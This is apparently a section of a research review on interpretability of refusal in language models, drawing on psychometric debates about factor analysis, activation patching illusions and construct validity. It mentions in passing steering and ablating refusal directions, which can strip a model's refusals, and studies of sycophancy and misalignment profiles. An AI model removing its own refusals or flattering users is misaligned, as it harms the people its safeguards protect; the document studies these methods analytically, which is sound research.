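The biggest apparent difference, between refusal and sycophancy, may come from how many outcomes each study measured. Joad and colleagues described their 11 refusal directions as one control, but they based this on the refusal rate alone. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured three outcomes and described their three sycophancy directions as separate. If they had only counted replies that were sycophantic in any way, steering along the praise direction and the sycophantic-agreement direction would both have raised the count, and the two would have looked like one control. And when Joad and colleagues measured the reasons models gave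 for refusing, their directions had clearly different effects. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) similarly argues that two models with the same sycophancy score may fail for different reasons. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and found that models with similar overall rates could have very different profiles.

Counts based on variance are no easier to compare. It took 11 components to explain 80% of the variance in Llama's over-refusals, which is within the range for persona. But each over-refusal was a single prompt, while each role was an average over as many as 1,200 replies, and averaging removes most of the variation between replies.

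The cone search is the only method that has been used, in nearly the same form, to count dimensions for two behaviours. In larger models, it found up to five dimensions for both refusal and truth. In Gemma 2 2B, refusal seemed to support four dimensions and truth only two, but the two studies used different training targets and measures of success. No published study appears to have counted the dimensions of refusal and another behaviour in the same model with the same number of prompts, the same layer and the same criterion. Such a study would also have to measure several outcomes for each behaviour, such as whether the model refuses and what reason it gives.

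## When does a named component correspond to something in the model?

Intelligence researchers learned that a single factor can fit a set of test scores perfectly even if nothing inside the test-takers corresponds to it. Likewise, a named component of refusal may fit the data without corresponding to anything in the model. Intervening on the model can help test whether it does, but the results can also mislead.

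### One factor without one cause

In the early twentieth century, Charles Spearman argued that one general ability, now known as g, explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, answered with dice. Each "test" was the total of a set of dice, and some dice counted towards several tests. If two tests have n₁ and n₂ dice and share s of them, their scores correlate at

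$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2}}$$

A small version uses four tests and six dice. Each of the six pairs of tests shares a different die, so each test is the total of three dice, and any two tests correlate at 1/√(3 × 3) = 1/3. A one-factor model with a loading of √(1/3), or about 0.58, for every test predicts exactly these correlations. One eigenvalue is 2 and the other three are 0.67, so with enough throws Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis would both keep one factor, even though no die affects more than two tests.

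Thomson used ten tests and 145 dice, with each die counting towards at most five of the tests. Thomson and some students threw all the dice 36 times to imitate a class of 36 boys, and the scores passed Spearman's test for a general factor. Thomson also worked out the correlations for ten tests that did share a general factor. The two sets of correlations differed by only 0.016 on average, so it would have taken more than 1,000 boys to begin to tell them apart. Thomson concluded only that Spearman's calculations couldn't settle whether general ability exists.

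A later alternative to g is the mutualism model of 2006, which van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) describe in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*. In this model, abilities help each other grow during development, as language and reasoning might. Ability i grows at the rate

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{M_{ij}\, x_i x_j}{K_i}$$

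Here a_i sets the speed of growth, K_i is the level that the ability would reach without help, and M_ij is how much ability j helps ability i. Growth stops when

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \ne i} M_{ij}\, x_j$$

The limits K_i are uncorrelated, so people's differences don't come from a single underlying ability, but their final abilities still correlate. With four abilities, equally variable limits and every M_ij equal to 0.118, each pair correlates at 1/3. A general factor, overlapping dice and mutual help can therefore all produce the same correlation matrix.

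Suppose we measure how strongly a model refuses four kinds of request, and the model has six detectors that each respond to a different pair of those kinds. Factor analysis would find a "general refusal" factor even though the model has no general refusal state.

### Real attributes and summaries

Defenders of g have replied that such models reintroduce general ability in another form. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, discusses the later version of Thomson's theory, in which the mind contains many small "bonds" and any bond can help with any test, so each bond is already a piece of general ability. The objection is fair to the later version, but it doesn't apply to Thomson's original dice, because none of them counted towards more than half of the tests.

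Realists can also argue from genetics. *Intelligence indexes generalist genes for cognitive abilities* reports that the genetic effects on different abilities consistently correlate above 0.50, while the abilities themselves correlate at about 0.30 on average. However, genes that affect processes shared by several tests could also produce this pattern.

Data on how abilities change can distinguish explanations that predict the same correlations. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019) followed 227 children aged six to eight and replicated an earlier finding that vocabulary and reasoning help each other grow, as the mutualism model predicts.

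Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that factor models are hard to justify unless the factors are real. But they add that a factor that explains differences between people may not correspond to a process inside any one person. Similarly, a factor that explains differences between prompts may not correspond to any step in how a model processes a single prompt.

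Another option is to treat factors as summaries. *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014) compares g to the Dow Jones index, which is computed from share prices and doesn't cause economic growth. On this view, the best summary is the one that predicts best. Borsboom (2006) criticises personality researchers for treating principal components as biological tendencies with causal powers, because a component is only a weighted sum of test scores.

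A projection on a refusal direction is also a weighted sum. But a weighted sum can be a cause if something responds to it, as when investors sell because the Dow has fallen. Later layers of a language model could similarly respond to a projection, and interventions can help test whether they do.

### What interventions add

In the example with six dice, turning over one die would change two of the four scores, whereas changing a general factor would change all four. Changing one detector inside a language model would distinguish between these possibilities in the same way.

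The individual detectors are difficult to find. If a researcher instead steers along a direction that weights all six detectors equally, all four kinds of refusal increase by the same amount, as if the model had one general control. A refusal direction computed from many categories of harmful prompt could be such a mixture.

Ablation can reveal the mixture if the prompts are specific enough. When a prompt activates all six detectors equally, ablating the mixed direction removes the whole signal. When a prompt activates only one detector, with a strength of 1, ablation subtracts 1/6 from every detector, leaving the active one at 5/6 and the others at −1/6. Each of the two affected kinds of refusal then has a signal of 5/6 − 1/6 − 1/6 = 1/2, half its original strength. If the direction were a single general state, ablating it would remove the whole signal.

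### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a less obvious way for interventions to mislead. They studied activation patching, which copies all or part of an activation from one input to another. Their simplest example is a network that turns an input x into three hidden values and then into an output y:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

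The first value carries the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second could affect the output, but it is dormant, meaning it is zero for every input. Only the third carries the signal from input to output.

Now take the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't involve the third value at all. Copying the component along v from an input of 5 to an input of 1 adds (2, 2, 0):

$$(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1), \qquad y = 2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$$

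The output changes from 1 to 5, as it would if we had copied the third value. The difference comes from the first value, but the patch spreads it to the dormant second value, which the output does depend on.

The same direction would pass the tests that researchers use for refusal. Adding a multiple of v raises the output. Ablating v leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), so the output is −x + x = 0. An analyst would conclude that v is sufficient and necessary for the output, although the network doesn't normally use it to carry the signal.

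Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to Mary. They trained one direction in the residual stream and another inside a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. The table shows the percentage by which patching reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

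| Part of the activation copied | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Trained direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |

The disconnected part is the part that can't affect the output or, in the residual stream, doesn't affect three attention heads important for this task. In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depended on this part, and copying the whole activation slightly helped the model. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. They recommend working in the residual stream, as most studies of refusal do.

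In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling such effects illusions. They applied the same test to the third value in the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the disconnected part of its direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the genuine direction also fails the test.

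That result depends on the length of the remainder, which is less than 1. Rescaling the remainder to length 1 gives an output of 5, so the third value passes. But v then passes too, because its remainder points in the same direction. The test therefore can't distinguish v from the third value in this network, with or without rescaling.

Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak, because patching the feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues argue that a partial effect still matters when several parts of a model contribute to the same signal. They acknowledge that rotating the small network's hidden values would make v look like the genuine direction. But in a real model, the rotation would have to mix separate parts, such as a feed-forward layer and the residual stream. Whether v is an illusion therefore depends partly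 on which units are natural, much as the name of a factor depends on the choice of axes.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) attributes some of the large effects to how researchers train directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction to change how a small Qwen model completed film reviews. Just before the output, copying this direction moved the answer about three times as far as copying the whole activation. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the other way. Training that rewards larger effects favours such parts. Most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole activation.

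Difference-in-means directions have less of this problem because nobody trains them to have a large effect. In the models Tanyel and Ayvaz tested, the directions' total effect was 0.88 times that of copying the whole activation, excluding one task where the comparison didn't apply. The concern is greater for refusal cones, since researchers train those directions for their effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend always reporting the effect of copying the whole activation as a comparison. This would reveal many inflated effects, but not that of v in the small network, which is exactly as large as the effect of copying the whole activation.

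### What a valid name requires

Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is named for. Replication Index's *Attack on the Pseudometricians* (2024) argues that psychologists still use many popular measures without validating them properly. Denny Borsboom and colleagues have proposed a strict causal definition, cited by van der Maas and colleagues, under which a test is a valid measure of an attribute only if differences in the attribute cause differences in the scores.

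Projections onto an axis named "harm" should agree with other measures of harm and differ from measures of other things, which the multitrait-multimethod design checks. The axis should also predict harm in prompts from new sources, and steering along it should change the model's behavior only in ways that a change in perceived harm would explain.

An axis can do well on most of these checks and still have the wrong name. An axis for illegality would correlate with ratings of harm if most of the harmful prompts were about crimes. To tell which name fits, researchers need prompts that are harmful or illegal but not both. Crossing an empty street against the light may be illegal but is mostly harmless, and advice to stop eating for two weeks is legal but dangerous. The axis might also track the last token of a request, and researchers can test for that in the same way.

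The causal check requires predicting what else steering a component should change if its name is right. Steering towards harm should make a model refuse more, so an increase in refusals supports the name "harm". But steering towards refusal shouldn't make the model treat a cake recipe as dangerous. Removing Llama's refusal direction also made its moral judgments less accurate, which is unexpected if the direction represents refusal.

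### Changing harm and refusal separately

Neuropsychologists look for double dissociations to show that two abilities rely on different processes. In a double dissociation, one patient has lost the first ability but kept the second, and another shows the reverse. A single patient isn't enough, because the lost ability may just be the more demanding one.

To show that harm recognition and the refusal decision are separate components of a language model, one intervention would have to change harm recognition without changing the refusal decision, and another would have to change the refusal decision without changing harm recognition. The reply inversion task provides evidence of at most the second, because steering along the harm direction changed both the models' judgments of harm and their refusals.

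We should expect this if harm recognition feeds into the decision to refuse. Suppose the refusal state is R = H + P, where H is recognised harm and P is everything else that affects refusal. Raising H by 1 also raises R by 1, even though they are separate states. To change H alone, a researcher would have to raise it in an early layer and then restore R to its original value in a later one. If the model's output then described the request as potentially harmful but still answered it, that would provide the missing half of the evidence that the two states are separate.

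Matching a named component to something in the model is harder when directions overlap. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that a common way of matching variables to activations assumes that different variables occupy separate activations, which may not be true. If the harm direction is (1, 0) and the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8), steering one unit along harm also raises the refusal projection by 0.6. Steering one unit along (0.8, −0.6) raises the harm projection by 0.8 and leaves the refusal projection unchanged. Later layers could still turn the change in harm into a refusal, so the researcher would have to check the refusal projection there too.

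Distinguishing the two components also requires a separate outcome for each. In the toy model with one readout, refusal depends only on the sum of the two inputs, so measuring refusal alone can't distinguish them, even though they could represent different things. Asking the model whether a request is harmful adds a second outcome, but a general tendency towards negative replies could affect both outcomes.

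Thresholds can also produce a double dissociation when there is only one state. Suppose a model calls a request harmful when a single number s is above 1, and refuses when s is above 2. At s = 1.5, the model calls the request harmful but still answers it. Lowering s to 0.5 changes only the judgment, and raising it to 2.5 changes only whether the model refuses. Researchers can detect this by measuring the probabilities of both outcomes instead of only the final answers, because a single state would usually shift both probabilities together.

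Two studies each come close to demonstrating one half. Models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests kept most of their harm signal, and Llama's refusal projection barely fell when Reblitz-Richardson copied harmless content into harmful requests in a middle layer. But the second study measured projections, not whether the model still classified the request as harmful. No published study appears to have demonstrated both halves in the same model.

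### Where the names come from

Researchers often name an axis after the texts with the highest projections on it, which can make a weak axis look convincing. Suppose half of 10,000 prompts are harmful, and the projections of both halves are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and means 1 apart. The best threshold classifies only 69% of the prompts correctly. Yet about 19 of the 20 prompts with the highest projections would be harmful, so anyone who read only those would confidently name the axis "harm". A random sample from the whole range would show more accurately how well the axis separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

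The examples that most activate a component also depend on the data set. A 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, cited by Makelov and colleagues, found that the same neuron could appear to have different meanings in different collections of text.

Language models that write labels from such examples have the same problem, which may be why one of Joad and colleagues' latents got different labels in different data sets. A better model might write better descriptions, but it couldn't describe cases it wasn't shown.

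A label can also be right about when a component is active but wrong about what it does. A 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, cited by Wu and colleagues, tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. Some neurons correlated strongly with a concept but had little or no effect on predictions that involved it. Automated labels therefore need two checks. A second model can use the label to predict which new prompts will activate the component, and an intervention can test whether the component has the effect the label implies.

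Researchers name a difference-in-means direction after the contrast used to compute it, so they don't have to guess a name from examples. But the direction includes every average difference between the two groups of prompts, as happened with the "compliant persona" direction.

A good way to check a component's name would be to test it with a second contrast that shares only the named property with the first. For example, a researcher could compute one harm direction from chemistry questions and another from requests to write messages to a colleague, matching the harmful and harmless prompts in each set for length and final token. If the name is right, each direction should separate harmful from harmless prompts in the other set.
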